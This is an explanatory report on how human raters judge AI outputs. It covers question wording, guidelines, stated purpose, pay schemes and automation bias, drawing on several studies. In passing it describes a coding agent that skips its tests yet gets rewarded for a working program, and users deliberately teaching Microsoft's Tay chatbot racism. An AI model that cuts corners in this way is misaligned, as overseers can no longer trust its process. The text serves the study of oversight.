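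Raters can also change their own minds about close pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to their own past questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. They could rate one answer much better or slightly better, or the two about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 74% of the 46 cases where they had first called it much better, and in 59% of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. With so few cases, the gap could be chance, but it fits the earlier finding that extreme ratings are more stable than middling ones.

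The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on pairs with a clear preference. This makes the test more reliable but excludes close calls, which are likely to be common when a developer compares two versions of the same model. Removing the tie option wouldn't help either, because raters would just have to guess.

Asking raters how strongly they prefer a response identifies the close calls without discarding them, so a developer could give them less weight. But "much better" and "slightly better" are points on a scale, and raters may differ in how they use them as much as the painting experts differed in how they used 1 and 5.

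## The wording of the question and the instructions

People often call any rewriting of a question or its instructions framing, but it matters whether the correct answer has changed as well.

### Three kinds of change

Suppose a developer forbids its chatbot from stating medical dosages. A user asks about a headache, and the chatbot replies that adults can take one or two 200 mg ibuprofen tablets, as the packet says. A rater could reasonably answer no to "Is this reply harmful?" and yes to "Does this reply contain medical dosages?" These answers are consistent because the questions are about different things. The textbook version of the penicillin question also changed what raters were judging, since a reply can be acceptable in a chat but not good enough for a textbook.

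A framing effect, in the strict sense, occurs when rewording a question without changing its meaning changes people's answers. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made the idea famous by showing that people's tolerance for risk depends on whether a gamble is presented as a gain or a loss. To test for this effect, the developer could replace "Does this reply break the rule?" with "Does this reply comply with the rule?" Anyone who says yes to one should say no to the other, so if raters report more violations under one wording, the difference is due to the wording.

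The developer could also keep the question and explain it more fully, for example by adding that a dosage is any stated amount of a drug, even one copied from a packet. Raters who weren't sure whether "a couple of tablets" counts may then change their answers, as intended. But an explanation can also change the question's meaning. A definition that excluded drugs sold without a prescription would reverse the correct answer for the ibuprofen reply.

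The questions "Does this reply break the rule?" and "Does this reply contain medical dosages?" are harder to classify. If the rule forbids only medical dosages, they have the same correct answer, but a rater who says that a reply breaks the rule is also passing judgement on it.

### Facts and violations

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether people treat such questions as equivalent. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's rules for dogs and guidelines for forum comments, each prohibiting three features. The building's rules, for example, prohibited any dog that was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments and had MTurk workers judge them.

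Some workers never saw the code and only said whether each of the three features was present. If a worker said yes to any of them, the researchers recorded a violation. Other workers read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then marked which features were present. Twenty people judged each item in each condition, producing 40,000 sets of answers per condition for each code.

People who judged violations directly found fewer of them than the other group did. The average gap was 15–20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 for clothing and comments. For 11 of the 12 features, those who judged violations directly were also less likely to say that the feature was present. The two groups' verdicts differed significantly on 3.5% of the comments and 38% of the meals, and on 63% of the meals whose features the workers had disagreed about.

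The researchers ruled out several explanations for why workers who judged only the features answered differently from those who judged violations. The first group had less context, so the researchers told a further group, for example, that the clothes were for an office or school. This group's answers still differed from those of the people who judged violations. Asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference in a subsample, so there was no sign of a framing effect in the strict sense. It also didn't matter whether people marked the features before or after giving their verdict.

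Part of the gap may arise because someone who answers three questions has three chances to say yes by mistake. If the chance of a mistake is 5% on each question and the mistakes are independent, the chance of wrongly reporting a violation is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Such mistakes can't easily explain why people also reported individual features less often. The comparison also wasn't fully randomised, because the researchers recruited for the conditions in successive batches. They found, however, that demographic differences didn't account for the result.

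Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the item the benefit of the doubt when they judge whether it violates a rule, because a wrong verdict might harm someone, while a factual mistake only misdescribes the world. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) interpret the result similarly in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, a paper on why raters disagree. This remains a hypothesis, because the experiment didn't measure what participants thought their answers would lead to.

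Under signal detection theory, even a modest concern about harm could produce a gap of this size. Suppose half the items in a difficult batch are violations and a rater has a d′ of 1. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, β* is 1 and the rater objects to half the items. If the rater considers a wrongful objection one and a half times as bad as a missed violation, β* rises to 1.5 and the criterion moves to ln(1.5)/1 ≈ 0.41. The rater then objects to about 36% of the items, a fall of 14 points. On this account, the rate falls because the rater is more lenient, while the ability to tell violations from sound items stays the same.

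The difference carried over to AI models. Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each set of answers, then tested how well the classifiers predicted people's direct verdicts on new items. Classifiers trained on the feature answers were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the training data. For forum comments, training on direct verdicts raised accuracy by about 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model. Results for comments varied considerably between training runs, however.

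### Which question an overseer should ask

Balagopalan and colleagues argue that a system meant to reproduce human verdicts should be trained on verdicts, because one trained on factual answers will be harsher than the people it replaces, and those it judges may well object. They also point out that courts don't usually separate finding facts from reaching a verdict. Juries normally decide between guilty and not guilty without first reporting which facts they accept, and many officials give reasons only when someone challenges a decision.

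Factual questions are useful because other people can check the answers more easily. If a rater says that a reply contains a dosage, a colleague can look for it, but if the rater says only that the reply is objectionable, the colleague can't tell which part was the problem. Some designers also hope that factual questions will keep prejudice out of the decision, but Balagopalan and colleagues warn that factual data can be biased too. COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, learned from records of who was arrested again, which is a biased measure of who committed another crime. The researchers leave open which procedure is right when the facts are unclear.

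The advice to train on verdicts makes most sense when people's verdicts are the standard. Leniency is reasonable when applying a dress code, because a wrong verdict can harm the person being judged. That reason doesn't apply to a chatbot's reply, and accepting a dangerous reply can be much worse than rejecting a useful one. An overseer who approves an AI agent's actions may therefore do better with a factual question such as "Does this command delete files outside the project folder?"

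Factual questions work less well when a rule has unlisted exceptions. For example, the people who wrote a rule against giving dosages might not want to forbid a reply that quotes one from a news report about a hospital's mistake. A rater who judges directly whether the reply breaks the rule can take this into account, but a checklist based on whether the reply contains a dosage would count it as a violation.

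Before substituting one question for the other, a developer could measure how much the choice matters by putting each question to a separate group of raters on the same sample of replies and comparing the results. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that developers publish the questions they asked. They also recommend testing a model on verdicts people gave for the setting where it will be used.

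### Good outcomes and good decisions

Wording also matters when raters choose between two options side by side. "Which do you prefer?" leaves them to decide what makes one option better, but the algorithm that learns from their choices relies on an assumption about how they decide. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to bring raters closer to that assumption. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI on people's judgements.) Their raters compared short paths taken by a simulated delivery vehicle on a grid.

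The raters first learned that each move the vehicle made subtracted one point, each coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50 and ended the game. Two natural ways to compare paths are by partial return, which is the number of points the vehicle collects along the path, and by regret, which is the number of points it loses through its decisions compared with the best possible play.

An example with invented distances shows how the two can conflict. Two vehicles start ten moves from the goal, and each makes three. One turns away from the goal to collect two coins, and the other drives straight towards it.

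| | Away from the goal, two coins | Towards the goal, no coins |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Moves still needed | 13 | 7 |
| Best possible final score | −1 − 13 + 50 = 36 | −3 − 7 + 50 = 40 |
| Regret | 40 − 36 = 4 | 40 − 40 = 0 |

Partial return favours the detour by two points, and regret favours the direct route by four. The algorithms turn these differences into probabilities with the Bradley–Terry formula, so 88% of raters should choose the detour if they go by partial return, but only 2% if they go by regret. Partial return is the most common assumption, but if raters reject the detour, an algorithm that relies on it could wrongly infer that they dislike coins.

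In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned raters to three groups of nine and changed only the question each group answered. One group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" Compared with that group, raters asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" made choices slightly closer to partial return. Raters asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made choices closer to regret, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. These tests compared individual choices, and with only nine people in a group, one or two unusual raters could have strongly influenced the results.

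A question can also have an effect its author didn't intend. In another version of the game, tunnels sent the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly. The researchers asked some raters "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping they would judge a path by where the vehicle ended up, luck included. But the only statistically significant change in their judgements was towards regret, which ignores luck.

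Training had a stronger effect than rewording. The researchers taught one group of ten raters to calculate partial return and another group of ten to calculate regret, showed each group how to choose using its measure, and let them practise with feedback. Both groups' choices moved clearly towards the measure they had learned.

The researchers then repeated the training with new raters and had them judge a different game, in which a spaceship travelled to Earth and earned points in other ways. Training in partial return still affected raters' choices, but training in regret had no measurable effect. People who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect the cognitive load tired them. Raters without training already chose largely by regret, so there was also less room for improvement.

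### Whether raters should adapt to the algorithm

This approach seems backwards, because the developer wants to find out what people value but teaches them to answer in the way the algorithm expects. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express their values in choices, not the values themselves. Their reply has some merit, because a rater asked which path is better has to interpret the question somehow. If the developer wants to know about decisions and the rater is judging outcomes, correcting the misunderstanding doesn't distort anything.

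All the raters in these experiments had learned the same scoring rules, so the researchers could check whether an algorithm that learned from the raters' choices would play the game well. It usually played better when the raters had received training or a reworded question. The exception was the group trained in partial return and tested on the same game. Their choices fitted the algorithm's assumption much better than untrained raters' choices did, but the algorithm learned comparatively poorly from them. In a real project, nobody knows the true scoring rules, so the developer would see the better fit and might never notice the worse result.

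The developer could instead change the algorithm. If untrained raters mostly judge by regret, an algorithm that assumes regret depends less on their cooperation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues answer that a less realistic assumption may be easier to compute with or require less data. These are reasonable engineering concerns, but they don't justify telling raters to ignore something they care about.

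The researchers acknowledge that the difference between outcomes and decisions largely disappears when people judge single chatbot replies. It matters more for agents that work through many steps. Suppose a coding agent skips its tests and happens to produce a working program. Raters will reward the agent if they judge the immediate outcome, but not if they judge its decisions. A developer who wants careful agents should tell raters to judge the decisions.

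### What "safe" includes

Partial return and regret have exact definitions, but raters of chatbots more often have to judge whether a reply is "helpful" or "safe", words they can interpret in many ways. If a student asks for an essay, one rater may think the most helpful reply is the full essay, while another may think it is a suggested outline.

Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, studied how people interpret safety. Their 637 participants, recruited through Prolific and chosen to vary in age, gender and ethnicity, judged 1,000 AI-generated images together with their text prompts. The prompts came from a collection designed to provoke harmful images. Each person rated the harm in about 50 images and could add comments. The researchers analysed the resulting 5,372 comments.

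The comments suggest that raters counted different things as harm. One rater dismissed a distorted face as a harmless flaw, while another took a distorted face in a different image as a sign of pain. The instructions were to focus on the image, but some raters also judged the prompt, and noted that a racist prompt had produced an innocent picture. Others thought an image was more harmful because it didn't match its prompt. When the prompt asked for red paint over a sleeping man, 28 people marked the image as violent and 4 as not harmful. Several pointed out that the paint would look like blood to anyone who hadn't read the prompt.

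Raters may also differ over whose harm they are judging. Wang and colleagues asked people how harmful they found each image and how harmful others would find it. On a scale from 0 to 4, men rated the images 0.77 on average for themselves and 1.13 for others, and women rated them 0.98 and 1.21. The question "Is this image harmful?" could mean either, so two raters with the same opinions might give different answers.

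The comments were optional, so they can't show how common each interpretation is. People commented on only 17% of the images they rated, and a third of the people never commented. The researchers also didn't compare different instructions, so we can't tell from the study which wording would reduce the confusion.

One remedy is to split the abstract question into narrower ones, as a rubric does. *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) describes a small test of this on online comments. One group applied a definition from Maltese criminal law and said whether each comment was hate speech. Another group answered a series of questions, including whether the comment was negative, whether it targeted a minority and whether it contained a threat. The researchers derived a yes or no from those answers. Agreement was higher for the narrower questions (Fleiss' kappa of 0.69) than for the legal definition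 (0.54).

The researchers derived these verdicts from separate answers, just as Balagopalan and colleagues derived violations from features. Higher agreement therefore doesn't mean that the derived verdicts match the ones people would give directly.

### Definitions, rules and examples

A developer can also keep the abstract question and explain it. Researchers have studied instructions for crowd work a fair amount, but Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* that little of this research covers people who evaluate potentially harmful content. The best evidence from related work concerns hateful posts on social media.

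In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 people to three groups, which labelled the same 200 Twitter posts.

| Question | Explanation | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
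| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement among raters, while a short definition produced no more agreement than asking for personal opinions. Raters given the short definition also disagreed about much the same posts as raters asked for their opinions. Röttger and colleagues infer that people given little guidance fall back on their own views, even when the question refers to official criteria.

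Detailed guidelines make judgements more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, since the guidelines might omit a common insult. Röttger and colleagues advise developers to decide in advance whether to apply a policy or survey opinions, because detailed guidelines would hide real disagreements.

Showing raters a short definition can change their judgements without making them agree. For *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) asked 56 people about 20 German tweets on the refugee crisis. Those who saw no definition called 40.3% of the tweets hate speech but wanted to ban only 17.6%. The others saw Twitter's definition of the hateful conduct it banned. They called 32.6% hate speech and wanted to ban the same share. Their answers to the two questions differed in only 3.6% of cases, so they seem to have adopted Twitter's view that hateful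 tweets should be banned. The increase in support for bans was statistically significant, unlike the fall in the share called hate speech. Agreement was very low in both groups, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.18 and 0.29 across the questions.

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, measured how accurately 307 people on Prolific judged whether building entrances in 100 photographs were barrier-free for someone in a wheelchair. Some received only a general standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Others received exact rules: no steps, doorsteps no higher than 2 cm, and a handrail on every ramp. A third group received these rules without the height limit and the handrail requirement.

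| Instructions | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| General standard | 74.9% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% |
| Exact rules | 85.6% |

People with exact rules took 2.95 seconds per photograph, compared with 2.56 for those with the general standard. Over 100 photographs, they spent about 39 seconds more and got about 11 more right. People with incomplete rules didn't differ significantly in speed from people with exact rules, but they were hardly more accurate than those with the general standard. Paying people extra for accuracy had a smaller effect than giving them exact rules.

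However, a researcher had used the exact rules to decide which answers were correct. Someone who knew only the general standard might sensibly accept a gentle ramp without a handrail, and this would count as an error. The experiment is therefore good evidence that exact rules help people apply a particular policy, but weaker evidence that they help people recognise which buildings a wheelchair user can enter.

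None of these experiments varied the length of the instructions alone. Longer instructions usually contain more information, so it's hard to tell whether a benefit comes from the length or the content. Longer instructions are also harder to use, because raters have to remember them or keep looking things up. Röttger and colleagues say that long guidelines may require extra training and enough time for each item.

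Examples can show raters where a rule stops applying. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) compared instructions with and without examples on six labelling tasks, and crowd workers were almost always more accurate when they had examples. Ambiguous examples helped more than randomly chosen ones. For a rule about dosages, "take a couple of tablets" is therefore probably a more useful example than "take 200 mg of ibuprofen", which is easy to classify.

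Data from a large crowdsourcing marketplace support the same conclusion. *Understanding Workers, Developing Effective Tasks, and Enhancing Marketplace Dynamics* (2017) found less disagreement on tasks that included examples, and no significant relation between the number of examples and the time people took. Workers started tasks with examples after a median of 23 minutes, compared with 105 minutes for tasks without them. But people who include examples may also write better tasks in other ways, so the examples may not explain all of these differences.

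Poor instructions seem to be fairly common. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022) cites a review of 56 crowd tasks, of which 28% had incomplete, unrelated or ambiguous instructions. It adds that workers may then rely on their experience of similar tasks to decide what the requester wants. For example, a rater who has spent a month checking grammar might treat an unclear question about quality as a question about grammar.

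Unclear instructions may also reduce effort. In a survey of MTurk workers, *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) found that 31.6% put more or less effort into a task depending on how hard it was to understand. For confusing questions, such as those that call for subjective ratings, half of the workers wanted more context and 69.1% wanted to know the question's purpose.

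## What raters are told about purpose, stakes and pay

Most of the workers in that survey wanted to know what a confusing question was for, and a developer could easily tell them. Without changing the reply that workers see, it could say that their answers will train a medical chatbot, that a missed error might hurt a patient, or that each correct answer earns a bonus.

### Working harder or answering differently

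A message like this might persuade raters to read more carefully. They would then spend longer on each reply and become better at telling flawed replies from sound ones. Or they might read as before but answer differently, for instance by objecting to replies they would otherwise have accepted.

Rater A from the earlier example catches 70% of flawed outputs and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones, which gives a d′ of 1.81. Suppose A catches 82% after reading the message. If A still rejects only 10% of sound outputs, d′ has risen to about 2.20, and if A also spent longer reading, extra effort is the likely cause. If A now rejects 18% of sound outputs, d′ is about the same and A has only become more willing to reject outputs. A developer who counted only the flaws caught would see the same improvement in both cases.

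Extra time alone proves little, since a rater may be spending it worrying about how an answer will look. When a question has no right answer, researchers can't compute d′, so they can see only whether people took longer and whether they answered differently.

### Training an AI to share money

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. Both get their shares if the responder accepts, and otherwise neither gets anything. Responders often turn down offers of less than about 30% of the total, although someone who cared only about money would take any offer above zero.

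*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with this game. Each had roughly 200–300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU. The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. These participants rejected unfair offers more often than the others did, even when they had nothing to gain from a fairer AI. They still did so when they played again later, knowing that their choices no longer trained anything. The researchers conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit.

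*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two such experiments in more detail. In each of 24 rounds, participants played the responder and were offered $1 to $6 out of $10. Half of the offers came from a partner labelled as an AI and half from one labelled as a person. The table compares people who trained an AI with a control group that was told nothing about training. The last column is calculated from the reported test statistics and is in units of the standard deviation of participants' acceptance rates.

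| What people heard about the AI | People training it / control group | Drop in acceptance of offers of $1–3 |
|---|---|---|
| They would meet it later (experiment 1) | 110 / 103 | 0.36 |
| They would meet it later (experiment 2) | 127 / 101 | 0.62 |
| Only other people would meet it (experiment 2) | 107 / 101 | 0.69 |

People who would never meet the AI rejected unfair offers about as often as people who would meet it, so the hope of better offers later can't be the whole explanation. Another university account, WashU's *TRIADS-funded group studies how AI changes human behavior*, describes similar results when participants heard that nobody in the study would meet the AI.

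Rejecting an unfair offer cost participants little, though, because they received only 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round. Turning down $3 cost them at most 15 cents, and less than a cent on average. The people training an AI also saw a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder, while the control group didn't, so some may have changed their choices because they felt watched. The researchers didn't ask participants about their motives. Wouter Kool, one of the three researchers, told WashU that participants might not have been thinking about the future at all, and that the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to refuse unfair offers.

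The team's next experiments, reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), examined whether such choices are intuitive or deliberate. The AI learned to respond to proposals instead of making them, and in a later session either the participants or other people would make proposals to it. A calculating participant had good reason to accept low offers, because doing so earned money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers later. Participants in all three experiments still rejected unfair offers, and Treiman and colleagues infer that they relied more on intuition. The result is good evidence that participants weren't simply pursuing profit, but weaker evidence that they relied on intuition, because someone could think carefully and still decide that an AI should refuse unfair deals.

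The participants in these experiments all decided whether to take some money, and none of them graded an AI's output. The experiments therefore show that people may answer differently when they know an AI will learn from them, but not whether raters would judge a chatbot's replies more or less accurately.

Such a change is a problem for a developer who wants to predict how people bargain, but a developer who wants to know how an AI should bargain might prefer answers from people who had that purpose in mind. People can also set out to teach an AI bad behaviour. Treiman and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours because users had deliberately taught it to be racist and sexist.

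### When the AI's choices affect other people

Telling people that an AI will use their choices to make decisions for strangers doesn't always change those choices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) had 161 students choose 30 times between two ways of dividing points with a partner. All the students knew that an algorithm would learn from these choices and then make one more division for the pair. Some were also told that the algorithm would use their choices when it divided points for a future pair.

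| What else the students heard | Selfish choices | Average time per choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 11.4 s |
| The choices also affect a future pair | 71% | 11.9 s |
| They also earn half of what their counterpart in the future pair gets | 73% | 9.9 s |
| As above, but with a 50% chance of getting half of the other person's share instead | 59% | 13.9 s |

Information about the future pair made no significant difference to either measure, though with only 30 to 34 students in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect of a few percentage points. Students became less selfish and took longer only when they might be the recipient of the algorithm's decision. Money explains part of this, since even a purely selfish student would have made the selfish choice in only 80% of rounds under the last rule, but the actual share was well below that.

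This doesn't contradict the ultimatum-game results. The first group of students was already training an algorithm, whereas Treiman and colleagues' control groups weren't training anything. The two sets of experiments also used different games.

A rater's sense of responsibility may also depend on how many others contribute. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2021), people made more selfish choices when the algorithm learned from several people and each person's choices had less influence. A reward model may learn from thousands of raters, so being told "your answers will train an AI" could make each of them feel less responsible than someone training an AI alone.

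### Useful, unexplained and discarded work

Effort is easier to study in work that people can do well or badly. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired 2,471 MTurk workers in the United States and India to mark cells in medical images. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment. One group watched an instructional video that thanked them and explained that they were marking tumour cells for researchers who had more images than they could handle. A second group marked "objects of interest" and received no explanation. A third group also received no explanation, and was told that the researchers would discard its work.

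Each image contained 90 cells and took about five minutes. Workers earned 10 cents for the first image, 9 for the next, and so on down to 2 cents, and could stop whenever they liked.

| | Medically useful | Unexplained | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
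| Average hourly earnings | $1.34 | $1.41 | $1.49 |

Telling workers that the task had a medical purpose made them somewhat more willing to take part and about 23% more likely to label at least five images. It had little effect on quality. In the main analysis, the share of cells found was 0.7 percentage points higher among workers told the purpose than among those given no explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

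Knowing that their labels would be discarded had nearly the opposite effect on workers. They labelled about as many images as workers given no explanation, but the share of cells they found was 7.2 percentage points lower. This gap is larger than the one in the table because the analysis counted every image equally, giving more weight to people who labelled many, whereas the table counts every worker equally.

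The drop in quality may not have come from a loss of meaning. Chandler and Kapelner asked workers afterwards how meaningful the task was. Those told their work would be discarded rated it 3.44 out of 5 and those given no explanation rated it 3.54, compared with 4.37 for the medical version. A simpler explanation is that people take less care when they know nobody will check.

The quality figures also cover only people who stayed. Chandler and Kapelner suspect that those who left the discarded task would have done especially poor work, which would mean the true loss of quality was larger. If the extra workers attracted by the medical explanation were less careful than the rest, they would have lowered the group's average, which could hide a benefit of the explanation.

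The researchers counted the cells that workers found but not the marks they put in the wrong place. Without a false-alarm rate, the hit rate can't fully separate better perception from more clicking. Hourly earnings are also a poor measure of effort here because the pay fell with each image, so people who kept going earned less per hour.

A developer who explains a worthwhile purpose may attract raters and keep them working longer, but this experiment gives little reason to expect better judgements. Its workers labelled photographs of cells, and none of the experiments described so far in this section tested whether the stated purpose changes how people grade AI outputs.

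### Paying for accuracy

Raters also learn what matters from how they are paid, sometimes in ways the developer didn't intend. The obvious rule is to pay for correct answers on gold items. If every correct answer earns 10 cents, both kinds of mistake cost the rater the same amount. So in the earlier batch, raters would earn the most by using the lenient threshold, which catches only 11 of the 20 flaws.

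The developer can correct this by paying 40 cents for each correct judgement of a flawed item, which makes up for flawed items being four times as rare as sound ones. A rater who uses the threshold that pays best then catches about 16 flaws. This still works only for questions with known answers, and raters who learn to recognise these gold items can be careful only on them.

### Paying for agreement

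A developer without an answer key might pay raters for matching one another. Suppose a rater has looked up the Nobel Prize date given in the penicillin reply and is 95% sure that it is wrong. The rater also expects 80% of the others to miss the error and accept the reply. Each judgement pays 20 cents, either for being right or for matching one randomly chosen colleague.

| Answer | Expected pay for accuracy | Expected pay for agreement |
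|---|---|---|
| Object to the reply | 19 cents | 4 cents |
| Accept the reply | 1 cent | 16 cents |

When pay depends on agreement, this rater earns four times as much for hiding the error as for reporting it. The developer then sees higher agreement and may take it as a sign of quality.

The rule can also discourage reading. Two raters with the same abilities as rater A agree on about 77% of the outputs if they judge the batch independently. If one stops reading and accepts everything, they agree on 78%, because the other rater, like A, accepts that share. If both stop reading and accept everything, they agree on every output. So neither rater loses money by not reading, and both earn more if both stop.

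One correction is to base the bonus on how much more often two raters' verdicts match when they judge the same reply than when they judge different replies. This difference is the numerator of Cohen's kappa. Two raters who accept everything match every time in both cases, so their bonus is zero. Two careful raters match 77% of the time on the same reply and about 66% of the time on different ones, so they are paid for the difference of about 11 percentage points.

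The correction helps less when only one rater knows the date. If that rater's colleague objects to 20% of replies like this one and 22% of replies in general, objecting scores 0.20 − 0.22 = −0.02 and accepting scores 0.80 − 0.78 = +0.02. The correction almost removes the reward for hiding the error, but the rater still scores higher by hiding it than by objecting.

### Paying for honest probabilities

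The quadratic scoring rule described earlier rewards raters for stating the probabilities they believe, but it penalises small departures only slightly. The average loss is the square of the difference between the stated and the believed probability, so a rater who believes 30% and says 20% loses 0.01 points out of 1.

Raters who dislike uncertain pay may also report 50% instead of what they believe. A rater who believes there is a 30% chance that the reply is flawed, and says so, will score 0.51 if it is flawed and 0.91 if it is sound. Saying 50% guarantees 0.75, which is slightly lower than the honest answer's average score.

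The rule also doesn't guarantee that raters read the replies. A rater who knows that 20% of replies are flawed can answer "20%" every time and score 0.84 on average. Knowing exactly which replies are flawed would raise the average to 1, which is only 19% more pay for far more work. A developer could pay only for the part of the score above 0.84, so that a rater who ignored the replies would earn no bonus.

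### When a bonus helps

Chien-Ju Ho and three colleagues found in 2015 that bonuses for good work on MTurk raised quality only on tasks where more effort led to better answers, and only if the bonus was large enough for workers to notice. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported in 2009 that a higher rate of pay for everyone led MTurk workers to do more tasks but not to do them better.

Effort helps with tasks such as looking up a date in a chatbot's reply, but a rater who doesn't know which rule to apply needs clear rules. In the earlier experiment on wheelchair access, exact rules improved accuracy more than a bonus did. There is little evidence from real AI outputs. When people corrected an AI's labels in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a pay incentive increased the number of corrections only negligibly.

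Published studies are also hard to compare. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowd workers made decisions with AI help. Only 47 of them described both a basic payment and a bonus, and researchers mostly gave no reason for the amounts they chose. If workers in one study catch more AI errors than workers in another, pay may explain the difference.

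### Warnings and scrutiny

Warning raters that mistakes could do serious harm might well change their thresholds without making them more perceptive. If a rater concludes from the warning that a missed flaw is four times as bad as a false alarm, the effect should be the same as paying four times as much for flawed items. In the earlier batch, the rater would catch about five more flaws and raise about eleven more false alarms, without reading any more carefully.

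This is a prediction from signal detection theory. None of the studies described here tested it by giving raters of AI outputs different warnings about the stakes. Crowd workers may also not take such a warning seriously. Kaur and colleagues point out that workers asked to play a judge or a doctor can care more about the payment than about the imagined consequences.

The evidence on accountability is better, and it involves real AI outputs. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) asked 220 people on Prolific to identify 50 blurred images by choosing from 16 categories, such as bear or bicycle. After each answer, they saw an AI's suggestion, which they knew was right 85% of the time, and could switch to it. At the end, the researcher picked one round at random and paid $5 if the final answer in that round was correct.

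Everyone had to join a short video call to find out whether they had won. Half of them also knew that, on the call, the researcher would compare how often they had followed the AI with the average.

| | Ordinary call | Call with a review of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it differed from theirs | 78.7% | 71.8% |
| Final answers correct | 80.9% | 78.2% |

People who expected the review followed the AI less and made more mistakes. Expecting it didn't make them work harder. They didn't spend significantly more time on their first answers or on their decisions about the AI's suggestions, and their first answers were no more accurate. Participants seem to have felt uncomfortable about looking dependent on the AI, since 42 of those expecting a review said the call made them uncomfortable, compared with 27 of the others. Avoiding that discomfort cost them about 14 cents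 each in expected winnings.

The effect appeared mainly among the roughly 84 participants who weren't white, and white participants showed almost none. Almog treats this comparison as exploratory, and it needs repeating because the groups were so small.

The review concerned how often people used the AI, not how often they were right, and a review of their errors might have had a different effect. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review of research on accountability supports this distinction. They concluded that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people don't know what their audience wants to hear and expect it to care about how they reached their decisions. A company that reviews how often its staff approve an AI agent's actions may therefore get fewer approvals rather than more careful ones. In the image task, using the AI less led to more mistakes, because the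 AI was right 85% of the time and people's first answers only 47%. If the AI had been less accurate than the people using it, relying on it less would have reduced their mistakes.

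## Reviewing what an AI has already proposed

The people in Almog's image task gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Many raters instead start with the AI's output, such as a document label, an exam grade or a proposed command, and then accept or reject it.

Suppose an AI fact-checker has examined the penicillin reply and found nothing wrong. A rater who judges afresh answers "Does this reply contain a factual error?" A reviewer answers "The AI found no factual errors. Is it right?" Both answers depend on the same date, but the reviewer has already seen a verdict. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Agreeing is also easier, since it takes one click, while disagreeing may mean naming the error, looking up the right year and typing it in.

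Accepting every proposal from an AI can be the best a reviewer can do. If the AI is right 75% of the time and the reviewer knows nothing about the subject, accepting everything gives 75% accuracy, and the reviewer can't do better. Reviewers are biased when they accept the AI's errors more often than their own knowledge would lead them to. To measure that bias, researchers need a comparison group that judged the same items without seeing a proposal, and several of the studies below lack one.

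### Automation bias and confirmation bias

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes automation bias as the tendency to assume a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, wherever the belief came from.

A rater who accepts the fact-checker's verdict because they think computers rarely get dates wrong shows automation bias. Another rater might search the web, find a page saying that Fleming shared the prize with Florey and Chain, and stop reading before reaching the year. This is confirmation bias, and it could also happen if a colleague, rather than software, had vouched for the reply.

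An experimenter could separate the two by telling some raters that a verdict came from an AI and others that it came from a person. If raters accept more errors when told the verdict came from an AI, the source affects their judgement. The distinction also affects the remedy, because making raters check more should help when they accept verdicts without checking them, but may do little when their checking is one-sided.

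### When disagreeing takes more work

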